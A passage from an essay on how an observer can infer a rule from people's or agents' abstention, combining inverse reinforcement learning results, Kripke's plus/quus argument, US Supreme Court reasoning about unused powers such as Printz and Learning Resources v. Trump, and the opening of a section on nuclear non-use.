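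The models learned most from their own violations, less from others' violations, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It watched others make 173 such moves without a penalty and kept the belief until it received a penalty itself. By the arithmetic above, a few of those moves should have refuted the belief. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

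### Rules that nobody breaks

The main objection to this view is that a rule nobody breaks produces no reactions to observe. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions. *NormGym* avoids the problem because at least one other agent breaks the rule in every learning episode.

Learners in the simulated park drop a rule once the sanctions stop. In one part of the park, the last punishers left around step 463, and by step 560 no agent there believed in a rule. This was reasonable, since nobody was left to enforce one. But Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions may also stop because everyone has accepted the rule. A learner would then drop the rule when it was most widely accepted, and would recover it only after somebody was punished again.

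Defenders of the view can point to reactions that don't require a completed breach. Hart's account includes the pressure people put on someone about to break a rule. A neighbour may call out to a child running towards the grass, and the House of Representatives condemned a third term five years before Grant sought one. People also justify themselves. A resident who carries a stretcher across the lawn may explain afterwards why he had to, and one who is late may say that he couldn't take the short cut.

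Teaching is another source of evidence. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) reports that children react negatively to people who break norms by the age of two or three, so they must learn many rules early. Children and newcomers are also the most likely to break a rule by mistake. On an estate where families come and go, residents will therefore make some corrections even if everyone who has lived there for long obeys the rule. New states are rare, so this evidence helps international lawyers less.

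An investigator can also ask people about a hypothetical breach. Mattei-Gentili reports that Bicchieri recommends asking how they expect others to react, because asking whether they would condemn the act themselves reveals only their personal values. The two answers can differ. For example, most residents may think the ban on crossing is pointless but still follow it because each believes the others care.

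Finally, someone can break the suspected rule on purpose to see how others react. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest this for software agents, partly because another agent might lie about the rules. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to behave like lodgers in their own family homes. Their relatives were bewildered and demanded explanations, although nobody had ever stated a rule against such behaviour. But some thought the student was ill, and bewilderment shows only that the behaviour was unexpected. Blame is better evidence of a rule, especially when it comes from people the act does not harm.

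The delivery company could have its robot put one wheel on the grass while residents are watching. At worst, this would flatten a little turf and annoy somebody. Nobody could responsibly test a suspected prohibition on killing this way.

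## The view that conduct alone can never settle which rule is followed

Suppose the company puts a wheel of its robot on the grass and a resident orders it off. His objection may be to robots on this lawn, to anything on any lawn, or to robots anywhere. A sceptic holds that more than one rule always fits what an agent has done and left undone so far, so an observer who settles on one must be relying on something besides the agent's conduct.

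Philosophers reached this view by thinking about arithmetic. Computer scientists and economists have proved versions of it for rewards, and their theorems also show which kinds of extra evidence help.

### Plus and quus

The philosophical argument comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Imagine a man who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that by his own past standards the answer is 5, because what he always meant by "plus" was a different operation, "quus":

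- x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are smaller than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum the man has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Kripke's sceptic adds that nothing in the man's mind settles which rule he was following either. Any instructions he gave himself were finite too, and the sceptic can reinterpret them in the same way.

The same argument applies to abstention. The month of film from the estate fits at least three rules, which differ only in cases the film does not show.

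| Rule | Another lawn, with people watching | This lawn, with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| Never cross this lawn | May cross | Must keep off |
| Never cross any lawn | Must keep off | Must keep off |
| Never cross any lawn while watched | Must keep off | May cross |

The likelihood ratio between any two of these rules is 1, no matter how long the film is. The company could separate the first rule from the other two by filming the same residents near another lawn. The third is harder to test, because residents who know about the camera know they are being watched. A hidden camera would solve that problem, but the sceptic can then propose a rule that no camera can test today, such as "never cross a lawn before next January".

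The main reply is that an observer need not take all these rules equally seriously. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that this makes addition a better interpretation of the man's practice than quus, which departs from addition at an arbitrary point. Similarly, the rule that expires in January has very low prior odds, and evidence that fits both rules equally well does not change them.

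Kripke had already considered an appeal to simplicity and thought it missed the point. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what the man meant, but Kripke's sceptic doubts that any fact makes either hypothesis true. The delivery company can leave that doubt aside because it only needs to predict what the residents will do and tolerate.

The reply is weaker for abstention than for arithmetic. Nobody is tempted to use quaddition instead of addition, but plenty of people keep a rule only while others can see them. An observer cannot dismiss that alternative as artificial, so he needs evidence about what people do when they think they are alone.

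### One walk, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B or dislike A.

One large family of equivalent rewards has an exact description. Assign any number Φ to each place, and change the reward for every move as follows:

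new reward = old reward + Φ(place left) − β × Φ(place reached)

Here β is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives the next moment relative to the present one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the agent behaves exactly the same under the old reward and the new one, because the change subtracts at the next step whatever it adds at the current one.

Suppose there is no discounting (β = 1) and Φ is 50 on the lawn and 0 everywhere else. Under the new reward, a resident loses 50 points for stepping onto the grass and gains 50 for stepping off. He will cross exactly as often as before. An engineer who saw the 50-point loss in a program's output might take it for a prohibition, although it has no effect on where anyone walks.

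Kang also reports a more encouraging result from Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). If an observer knows an agent's choices completely and knows how actions change the world, these shifts are the only uncertainty left about the reward. Economists remove that uncertainty by fixing the value of one action in each situation. In his 1987 study of how a manager decided to replace bus engines, John Rust built the value of replacing an engine into his model and estimated everything else relative to it. The method works only because the economist supplies a value that the manager's conduct does not reveal.

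### What "never" can mean

These results assume an agent that usually chooses well but sometimes slips, as in Scobee and Sastry's method. An observer can then infer the strength of an aversion from how rarely the agent slips. If crossing the lawn is worth 10 points less to a resident than taking the path, he will cross about once in 22,000 walks, and if it is worth 20 points less, about once in 485 million.

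An observer with unlimited film could tell these two residents apart. If his film shows 1,000 walks and no crossing, he can say with 95 percent confidence only that the difference is at least 5.8 points. A million walks without a crossing would raise that figure to 12.7. A record of pure abstention therefore sets a lower limit on the aversion but no upper limit, and the lower limit rises slowly as walks are added.

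Even unlimited film of an agent would not reveal the reward it assigns to some acts. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shifts like the one above and by changes on a "null set", the situations and acts that have zero probability of occurring. An engineer could set the reward there to plus or minus a million without changing what the agent does.

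This theorem describes the fence better than it describes a prohibition. In this model, an agent with finite likes and dislikes gives every available act some probability, however small. Whatever they want, all such agents therefore give zero probability to the same acts, which are the ones none of them could do. A resident who would never cross an open lawn does not fit the model, because only an infinite penalty, which amounts to a ban, would reduce his probability of crossing to zero. Within the model, then, a true "never" would be evidence of either a ban or a fence, but no finite record can show that "never" is true.

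### The resident who longs to cross

So far the observer has known how well residents pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into conduct, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the conduct. Their first theorem is that any reward fits any conduct, because one can always choose a planner that produces that conduct from that reward.

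A resident who always walks round the lawn could therefore be any of these people:

- someone who dislikes crossing and acts sensibly on that dislike;
- someone who longs to cross and always does the opposite of what he wants;
- someone who wants nothing and walks by rote.

Footage of the person near other lawns or on other errands may not help, because each description can account for everything the person does anywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a helper who has to act on the person's wishes cannot rule out a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

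A preference for simple explanations, which worked against quus, fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program for the man who does the opposite of what he wants is hardly longer than the sensible man's, because it only reverses two signs. The description of the man who walks by rote is among the simplest, whereas a realistic account of human wishes and biases is complicated. An observer who preferred the shortest description might conclude that the residents want nothing. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen description is short.

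To get further, the observer has to make assumptions about what people want, or how well they pursue it, that observation alone cannot supply. The paper calls these normative assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally.

A delivery company need not worry about residents who do the opposite of what they want, but smaller errors about rationality are a real danger. A resident may walk around the lawn out of habit, even though he would gain by crossing it and has no objection to doing so. A program built on the assumption that he chooses well will mistake his habit for a rule against crossing.

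### A ban or a price

Even if residents do choose well, an observer still has to distinguish a ban from a penalty. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* treats every constraint as a penalty. In its simulated grids, an agent loses 4 points for each step in one of the four main directions and 50 points for breaking a constraint. An agent that always takes the best route will make a detour of 12 such steps (48 points) to avoid breaking a constraint, but will break it if the detour takes 13 (52 points). On a grid with only short detours, nobody could tell this agent from one that never breaks constraints.

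The remedy is to raise the stakes. The table describes an agent that faces a penalty of 50 and, as in the earlier model, sometimes slips. Its last column shows how strongly one abstention favours a ban over that penalty, assuming that an agent under a ban always abstains.

| Gain from crossing | Gain minus penalty | How often the penalized agent crosses | Likelihood ratio from one abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
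| 10 | −40 | Almost never | 1 |
| 40 | −10 | Once in 22,000 occasions | 1.00005 |
| 50 | 0 | Half the time | 2 |
| 60 | +10 | All but once in 22,000 occasions | about 22,000 |

A single abstention at a gain of 60 would multiply the odds that the agent follows a ban by 22,000, while a thousand abstentions at a gain of 40 would raise those odds by only about 5 percent.

The sceptic can answer that a penalty of 100 would explain the abstention at 60, and a large enough penalty would indeed explain abstention at any gain the company can offer. But each time the robot refuses a larger gain, the smallest plausible penalty rises. Once that penalty exceeds anything the robot could gain by crossing, the company no longer needs to know whether the rule is a penalty or a ban.

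An agent that crosses at 60 is not following an absolute ban, but may still be following a rule with exceptions. The resident who crosses to help a collapsed neighbour may think that helping is worth the penalty, or that the rule does not apply to emergencies. Offering him money to cross could show which. If he is weighing the penalty against the benefit of crossing, a large enough sum should also persuade him.

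### Prices that change with the errand

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study rules that limit conduct without forbidding it, by requiring some measure of that conduct to stay within a limit on average. They prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with such a limit behaves exactly like an agent without one that is suitably penalized for the same conduct, so an observer could not tell the two apart by watching a single task.

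However, the penalty that would reproduce a resident's conduct depends on the task. Suppose a resident allows himself to cross the lawn on at most one walk in ten. On an errand where crossing gains 3 points, an agent without this limit would cross just as often if crossing carried a penalty of 5.2 points. On a second errand, where crossing gains 10 points, the resident still crosses on one walk in ten, but an agent with the same 5.2-point penalty crosses on 99 walks in a hundred. The penalty would have to rise to 12.2 points to match the resident. If the company learned the penalty from the first errand and built it into a robot for the second, the robot would cross the lawn on almost every walk.

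The 2023 paper therefore warns against ignoring constraints and learning only the adjusted reward. It proves that a learned reward will work under new constraints and new conditions only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. The shifts described earlier are harmless on the estate where the program learned them, but may not be elsewhere. One such shift subtracts 50 points when the robot steps onto the grass and adds 50 when it steps off. If a new gate lets the robot onto the grass without the deduction, the robot can gain 50 points every time it goes in and steps off again.

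Engineers have nevertheless made good use of the similarity between constraints and penalties. Methods such as the one in Malik, Anwar and colleagues' *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* solve a constrained problem in every round of their search, which can be harder than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth showed in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two approaches are equivalent for a broad class of constraints. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a later summary of that work, reports that the ordinary method matched or outperformed the constrained ones in simulation.

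This makes the engineering easier, but it also supports the sceptic. If a penalty explains the demonstrations as well as a constraint does, the success of a constraint-learning program is no evidence that the demonstrators were under a ban. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether engineers can generally build constraints into rewards in this way. The equivalence of budgets and prices suggests that they can if the robot repeats the demonstrated task, but the example of the resident's budget is a reason for caution if the robot has new errands.

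### Ten errands instead of one

A ban should hold whatever the agent is trying to do. A guest should not break his host's plates, whether he is making toast or washing up, and, as Chou and colleagues point out, a car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Watching an agent do several tasks may therefore reveal a rule that watching it do one cannot.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a game between two programs. One searches for the most rewarding conduct that the current constraint allows. The other adjusts the constraint to penalize whatever the first program does that the experts do not. With only one task, the second program tends to forbid every place the expert did not visit. With several tasks, it has to find a constraint that all the experts obeyed, so it cannot forbid a place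 any of them needed to use.

They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could physically walk through the walls, but the experts had learned not to. When the program learned from demonstrations of a single task, it inferred walls that didn't exist, which would have made more than half of the ten tasks impossible. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining them also failed. When the program learned from all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the true layout. Watching residents on many errands would also help the delivery company, because a corner of the estate that looks forbidden on nine errands may be on the direct route for the tenth.

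Certainty would take far more data, because demonstrations cannot distinguish between constraints that differ only in places no expert visits. Kim and colleagues prove that a set of perfect experts would identify the constraint if there were as many experts as combinations of place and action, each expert went right up to the limit of what the constraint allows, and none was a mixture of the others. On a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, that means 100 experts. Even then, the scale of the constraint stays unknown, so the demonstrations would show which conduct counts against the limit but not how large a penalty to attach to it.

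Kim and colleagues regard this standard as too strict in practice. They prove that if a program learns a constraint from enough tasks, drawn at random from the kind the robot will face, the constraint will work well on average for new tasks of that kind. The company could rely on this result if its parcels went to the same doors as the residents, but relying on it would be less safe if the company started delivering at night.

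### Demonstrators with unknown aims

In all these experiments, the program was given each expert's goal. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) do without that information in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They consider drivers who have different routes and styles but follow the same rules, such as keeping a proper distance from other cars.

Lindner and colleagues prove that there may be no single penalty that explains all the drivers at once, even for two tasks with known rewards. The resident who crosses on one walk in ten shows why. If he always chooses perfectly and has no budget, he will cross on some walks and not on others only when he is indifferent between the two routes. The penalty must then exactly equal the gain, which is 3 points on the first errand and 10 on the second. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by learning one shared constraint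 and scaling its penalty separately for each task.

Instead of learning a penalty, Lindner and colleagues use the fact that if two ways of behaving both stay within a limit on average, so does any mixture of them. Suppose one resident spends four minutes of each trip on the service road and none on the cycle path, and another spends two minutes on the path and none on the road. A robot that copies each of them on half its trips will average two minutes on the road and one on the path, so it stays within every limit that both residents respect. A robot that spends four minutes on the road and two on the path on every trip might break a limit on the combination.

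They also prove that no conduct outside these mixtures can be guaranteed safe. For any such conduct, there is some set of aims and constraints under which every demonstrator chose the best permitted option and that conduct is forbidden. An observer who knows nothing about people's aims therefore cannot infer that anything beyond what they did is permitted. He cannot infer a prohibition either, because the same record fits people who were free to do anything and wanted to do what they did.

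The resulting robot is safe, but Kim and colleagues object that it can only replay combinations of earlier behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving that the loss in performance disappears as demonstrations accumulate. Their proof requires that the new tasks resemble the old and that the demonstrators choose well, which is again an assumption about the demonstrators' rationality.

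### What the sceptic has to concede

The sceptic's argument is weakest when an observer has a short list of rules to choose from. The observer can test two rules against each other if they require different conduct in a situation he can bring about. Two tests, one at another lawn and one with a hidden camera, would distinguish between the three lawn rules in the table above. The claim that conduct can never settle the matter holds only if the sceptic may keep adding rules, most of which will be as artificial as quus.

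The sceptical argument also applies to statements. A government may declare that international law forbids it to prosecute foreign ministers, but its declaration, like its conduct, is finite, and fits both a rule about all foreign ministers and a rule about only those appointed before 2030. The argument therefore gives lawyers no special reason to prefer statements to abstentions. It gives them no special reason to prefer rebukes either, since these also cover only the cases in which somebody delivered one. Kripke's solution was that people may say a man is adding as long as his answers keep agreeing with theirs. In practice, lawyers and engineers also have to settle for continued agreement in new cases.

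The view is still right that every inference from abstention to a rule depends on assumptions about the agent's goals and how well it pursues them, and that the inference is weakest for conditions no one has tested. An observer can allow for this by claiming no more than the tests support. After a month of film and a few experiments, the company might be justified in saying that the residents keep off lawns of this kind when they believe someone can see them, even if crossing would save ten minutes. It would not yet know what they would do at night, or if crossing would save an hour.

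## Whether the agent had the chance and a reason to act

An observer can find out how often the residents had a chance to cross the lawn, and what they would have gained, before asking why they keep off it. The four views disagree about how much this information proves. Traditional international lawyers treat it as only a first step, because a state with every opportunity and incentive to act may still have held back out of courtesy. Those who trust abstention when the agent gives up a benefit think that strong enough evidence of opportunity and incentive can replace direct evidence of belief.

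American judges have had the same argument about government powers that nobody had used before. If officials left a useful power unused for generations, they may have believed that the law forbade them to use it.

### Sheriffs and jailers

In 1993 Congress ordered local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress may not make state and local officers carry out a federal program in this way. No text in the Constitution addresses the question, so Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, began with history. He reasoned that if earlier Congresses had "avoided use of this highly attractive power", they probably thought they did not have it.

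The early Congresses passed many laws that gave duties to state judges, such as recording applications for citizenship. Scalia found none that gave duties to state executive officers, apart from a law carrying out the Constitution's clause on fugitives. Congress was evidently willing to use state officials, so a general reluctance to involve them cannot explain why it passed almost no such laws for executive officers.

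He also found that Congress plainly needed help in 1789, when the new government had to hold its prisoners somewhere. Congress recommended that state legislatures pass laws requiring their jailers to take the prisoners, and offered 50 cents a month for each one, but it did not order the jailers to take them. When Georgia refused, Congress let the federal marshal rent a temporary jail. This episode is stronger evidence than decades in which the question never arose, because Congress needed help and had been refused, yet still gave no order.

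It does not show why Congress held back. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought that a proper concern for state governments readily explained the restraint. He noted that the majority had found no member of Congress who mentioned a constitutional doubt about the jails. The two sides also disagreed about 1917, when President Wilson asked state governors to help run the military draft instead of commanding their officers. Scalia was impressed that Wilson took such care to respect the states' independence even in wartime. Stevens took the request as evidence that Wilson was "an effective statesman".

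The power to command state officers may also have been less attractive than Scalia supposed. Supporters of the Constitution had predicted that state officers would collect federal taxes, which suggests they thought Congress could use those officers. Scalia replied that these supporters expected the states to consent, and that states did help a great deal voluntarily. But if states usually helped when asked, Congress had little to gain by commanding them. Scalia's reply therefore weakens his own inference that Congress didn't use the power because it thought it had none. The Supreme Court called the historical practice "not conclusive" and relied more on the structure of the Constitution and its own earlier rulings.

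### Why a legislature leaves a power alone

Later opinions dropped the condition that the unused power be attractive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which upheld, as a tax, the requirement that most Americans have health insurance, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a lack of precedent is sometimes the most telling sign of a severe constitutional problem. Litman (2017), in *Debunking Antinovelty*, shows how quickly lawyers began to argue from novelty. Only one of the two main opening briefs against the handgun law mentioned its novelty, and only once. The states' opening brief against the insurance law used "unprecedented" 21 times.

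Litman, an American constitutional lawyer, thinks that a law's novelty is almost no evidence of what earlier Congresses believed about its constitutionality. Over the thirty years before she wrote, Congress passed between 1 and 7 percent of the bills introduced, and nobody supposes that it thought all the others unconstitutional. A bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, who answer to different voters, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A committee chairman can kill it by never scheduling a hearing. Members also run out of time, think a bill is sound but bad politics, or wait for a broader reform.

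In von Wright's terms, Congress has the ability to pass such laws but often cannot succeed on a given occasion. A majority of one chamber may try for years to use a power and fail each time, and the statute book will look the same as if nobody had tried. Litman gives the example of *Alden v. Maine* (1999), in which the Court inferred from a lack of statutes that early Congresses did not believe they could let private people sue a state in its own courts. The history it relied on left out bills that would have subjected states to such suits.

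She also points out that a legislature that chooses one tool leaves the others unused. To keep guns away from schools, Congress could punish people who carry them there, tax those people, pay the states to punish them, hand the matter to an agency, or override the gun laws of states that fail to act. Choosing to punish people directly doesn't mean Congress has judged the other four unlawful. A reason to act can also arise late. For example, Congress had little reason to regulate state governments as employers until they employed a great many people.

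Limiting the inference to attractive powers, as *Printz* did, would answer some of these objections, but Litman doubts that judges can tell which powers were attractive. She thinks Scalia misjudged this in *Printz* itself, because supporters of a strong federal government did not want to depend on state officers, whose competence they doubted.

That is a good objection to *Printz*, but her wider argument proves less than she wants. Even if any one Congress is unlikely to legislate, the chance that at least one of many will do so can be high. Suppose that a Congress with no constitutional doubts had only a 3 percent chance of using a certain power. The chance that ninety such Congresses, over 180 years, would all leave it unused is about 6 percent, so the record would multiply the odds that Congress perceived a limit by about 16. As in *Nicaragua v. Colombia*, the factor would be much smaller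 if a single shared reason could explain the whole record.

According to Litman, Scalia had himself suggested a stricter test in a 1995 dissent, two years before *Printz*. He asked for "ample evidence" that governments had refrained from something because people thought it unconstitutional. The judges in *Lotus* wanted similar evidence from France. The test would also have changed the argument in *Printz*, where Stevens's main complaint was that such evidence did not exist.

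Justice Barrett addressed this problem in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). A federal law bars people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. A lower court had struck down the law because it found no sufficiently similar one from the founding era. The Supreme Court reversed, and Barrett added that a judge who demands a close match assumes that early legislatures "maximally exercised their power to regulate". She called this a "use it or lose it" view of legislative authority and rejected it. On her approach, a judge should look for the principle behind the laws that early legislatures passed, and should not assume they thought every law they did not pass was forbidden.

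### Presidents who wanted tariffs

Barrett nevertheless joined two later rulings that draw conclusions from non-use. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), she wrote for a majority that federal judges generally may not block a government policy for everyone when only some people have sued. One of her reasons was that judges had issued no such orders for most of American history. She doubted they would have failed to use this power if they had thought they had it.

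The other ruling is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act does not give him the power to do so. No earlier president had found that power in the Act, and all six justices in the majority agreed that this was "strong evidence" against it.

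In a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts explained why it was significant that presidents had not previously used the 1977 act to impose tariffs. They had regularly used the act for other purposes, and they had imposed tariffs on goods from car tyres to washing machines, but always under other statutes.

This record is better than the one in *Printz*. Most of the obstacles Litman describes don't apply, because a president can declare an emergency and sign an order without assembling a majority. Presidents certainly knew about the act. Justice Gorsuch cited a count by Congress's research service that they had issued about 4.5 executive orders and declared 1.5 new emergencies under it each year since 1990. They also gave up flexibility by not using it for tariffs, since the tariff statutes variously cap the rate, limit the duration or require an investigation first.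 A program for constraint inference looks for the same pattern, in which an agent repeatedly takes a longer route when a shorter one seems to be open.

Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, objected to the count of occasions. He wrote that recent presidents had not often had occasion to declare emergencies in which a tariff would help, and that the act was not a "use-it-or-lose-it" power. He counted more than 70 times that presidents had invoked it. Two examples in the majority's opinion support his point, though the majority cites them for another purpose. President Clinton used the act to ban diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. A tariff would have been of little use in either case, because he wanted to stop the trade altogether.

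The disagreement depends on how often a president with no legal doubts would have chosen a tariff in such emergencies, which neither side estimated. If he would have chosen one in 5 percent of them, then 70 emergencies without a tariff multiply the odds that presidents perceived a legal limit by about 36. If he would have chosen one in 1 percent, they multiply the odds by only 2. The tariffs that presidents imposed under other statutes are better evidence, because on those occasions they plainly wanted a tariff. But many of those occasions may not have amounted to a national emergency, in which case emergency powers were unavailable for another reason.

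Kavanaugh also relied on the one exception, a 10 percent surcharge that President Nixon put on many imports in 1971. Nixon's lawyers later defended it under an older act with the same wording, and an appeals court agreed with them in 1975, two years before Congress used that wording again. Roberts replied that Nixon had first invoked other statutes and turned to the older act only after importers sued. Gorsuch added that Nixon had at first rejected relying on that act.

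So at least one president knew of the power, considered it and put it aside. His lawyers then argued in court that he had it. That fits a president who isn't sure he has a power and prefers a statute that will survive a lawsuit. A resident may likewise keep off the lawn because he isn't sure whether there is a rule. His caution is evidence that the matter is unclear, but only weak evidence that he believes crossing is forbidden. Kavanaugh noted that, as far as anyone had shown, no administration had read the words to exclude tariffs.

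Barrett's positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The Supreme Court supported its inference with a 1941 case, *FTC v. Bunte Brothers*, in which it gave weight to non-use by officials "who presumably would be alert to exercise" a power. Presidents who regularly used both the emergency act and tariffs were alert in this sense, but founding-era legislatures had no such familiarity with most of the gun laws they never passed.

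Judges also infer what the law is from what officials believed it to be. Litman objects that Congress can be wrong about its powers. The objection matters less if we only want to know which rule an agent follows, because a mistaken belief in a limit restrains an official just as much as a correct one.

### How people weigh an absence

Ordinary people seem to reason roughly as the better judicial opinions call for. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* reports two experiments in which researchers varied how likely an absence was to occur by chance. Participants decided whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a real pattern much as a simple Bayesian model predicted, and they gave more weight to absences that were harder to explain by chance.

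Learning a language poses the same problem. *Learning absence exceptions to general rules* (Hsu and Chater, 2009) studies how people learn that a general rule has an exception when they encounter only correct examples. For instance, people say "give the library a book", but hardly anybody says "donate the library a book", and few parents ever correct a child who does. A child who has heard "donate" five times has little reason to notice that this form is missing, but after five hundred times its absence is conspicuous. The strength of the evidence depends on how often speakers used the verb and could have chosen the missing form, not on how many years the child has been listening.

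An observer must also know whether he would have noticed the act. *Inference About Absence* gives the example of a shopper who smells no durian, a fruit with a powerful odour, and concludes that the shop has none. His conclusion is sound only if he would almost certainly smell a nearby durian and would seldom imagine the smell. On the estate, twenty apparent abstentions multiplied the odds on a rule by about 1,250 when the alternative was that residents would cross 30 percent of the time. If the camera catches only one crossing in ten, the same footage multiplies them by about 1.8. Courts that search for old statutes face less of this problem because legislatures publish the laws they pass, though bills that die in committee are easier to miss.

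It also matters whose abstentions the observer has seen. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) propose that people think of a norm as a limit shared by everyone in a situation, whereas desires differ from person to person. A Bayesian model they built on that idea closely predicted which norms people inferred in two scenarios. People therefore seem to separate what someone wants from what the situation permits, at least when they see several individuals in it.

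Abstention by several people is better evidence of a norm than repeated abstention by one person. Suppose that 30 percent of people don't want the last cake on a plate, and that without a norm everybody else would take it. If five people leave the cake, the chance that none of them wanted it is 0.3⁵, and the odds on a norm rise by a factor of about 410. If one person leaves it, the factor is only 3.3, and it stays the same however often he does so, because he may be someone who never eats cake. The calculation assumes that the five people's desires for cake are independent. If all five have just finished a large dinner, their abstention is hardly better evidence than one person's.

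### An unbroken vase

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built a learner that models opportunity explicitly. It has no recording of anyone's behaviour and sees only the state of the room when the robot arrives. In one simulated room, the robot is told to reach a door, and the shortest path goes over a vase. The robot has been told nothing about vases, but a person called Alice has been walking about the room and the vase is intact. If she did not mind breaking it, she might well have done so by now. The learner infers that she does mind, so the robot goes round the vase.

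To reach that conclusion, the learner has to imagine every past that could have produced the present room. For each reward that Alice might be pursuing, it calculates

P(room today | reward) = the sum, over all such pasts, of P(start) × P(Alice's actions | reward) × P(their effects)

and it looks for the reward that makes today's room most probable. It therefore has to know a good deal about what Alice could have done: where she and the objects started, how long she has been active, what each action does, and how well she pursues her aims.

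An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice avoids vases the more trips she has made through the room. Suppose she has four equally good routes to her goal, one of which goes over the vase, and she picks among them at random if she doesn't care about vases. After one trip, the vase is only 1.3 times as likely to be intact if she avoids vases as if she doesn't care. After twenty trips, it is about 315 times as likely. The room looks the same in both cases, so a learner that wrongly believes Alice has lived there for years will be far too confident that she avoids vases. So will a learner that doesn't know a cleaner replaces broken vases.

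Shah and colleagues also describe a room in which their learner fails. The vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but it is on the robot's route. Because Alice had no reason to go near the vase, the learner gives broken vases almost no weight, and the robot breaks the vase. If the learner is not given Alice's starting point, its inference also includes walks that would have led her past the vase, so the vase's survival does count as evidence. The learner would be more careful in this room without the starting point, but only because its inference would include chances to break the vase that Alice never had.

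The delivery company could use the grass as evidence in the same way. People who regularly cut across a lawn wear a track in it. If nobody has reseeded the turf, an unworn lawn is evidence that people have not regularly crossed it for several seasons, including at night, when residents may think nobody can see them. But as with the vase, the company cannot tell from the grass whether people stay off it because of a rule or because they are fond of it.

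### Proving that there was a chance

An agent that follows no rule will act only if several things are true at once. For any period, the chance that it acts is

P(an occasion arises) × P(the agent knows of it) × P(it is able to act) × P(acting is worth the cost)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If all four are 80 percent, the agent acts in 41 percent of periods, and twenty periods without the act multiply the odds on a rule by about 38,000. If one of the four drops to 5 percent, the same record multiplies the odds by about 1.7. One weak condition can therefore ruin an otherwise excellent record, and the investigator should look hardest at the condition he is least sure of.

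A count of occasions should include only those on which acting would have served the agent's purpose. Colombia's count of 55 submissions came close to this standard, because it left out those in which the geology ruled out a claim. Gorsuch's count of orders is much looser, since it includes every use of the emergency act, whether or not a tariff would have helped.

The best evidence that an agent knew of an option is a sign that it considered the act and dropped it, as Nixon did at first. To judge whether the agent was able to act, an investigator can look for others in the same position who succeeded, or for attempts that failed. The International Law Commission's preference for states with an opportunity to apply the rule serves the same purpose. A legislature's ability to act needs closer scrutiny than a single official's, because its members may have tried and been outvoted.

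The hardest condition to establish is that the agent had enough reason to act, and the best evidence is often that it chose a harder way to get the same result. When Congress rented a jail in Georgia, or a president went through months of hearings to tax washing machines, they showed that they wanted the result. They gave up the money and effort that the easier method would have saved, which an investigator can estimate more easily than the value of a strip of seabed. The investigator must then subtract the easier method's drawbacks, such as offended governors and lost lawsuits. If those drawbacks were small, the chance and the reason to act can support a strong inference without any statement of belief. An investigator who leaves them out will mistake a tactful Congress or a cautious president for one that felt bound by a rule.

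## Whether restraint is principle or prudence: the non-use of nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This was still true in November 2026, when Cook (2026) wrote in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that an American nuclear strike would be the first since those two. Nuclear-armed states have fought many wars since 1945 and lost some of them. They knew they had working weapons, so neither inability nor ignorance explains why they didn't use them.

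The dispute is about motive, and historians have evidence that the judges in *Nicaragua v. Colombia* lacked. Minutes, tapes and memoirs record leaders discussing whether to use nuclear weapons.
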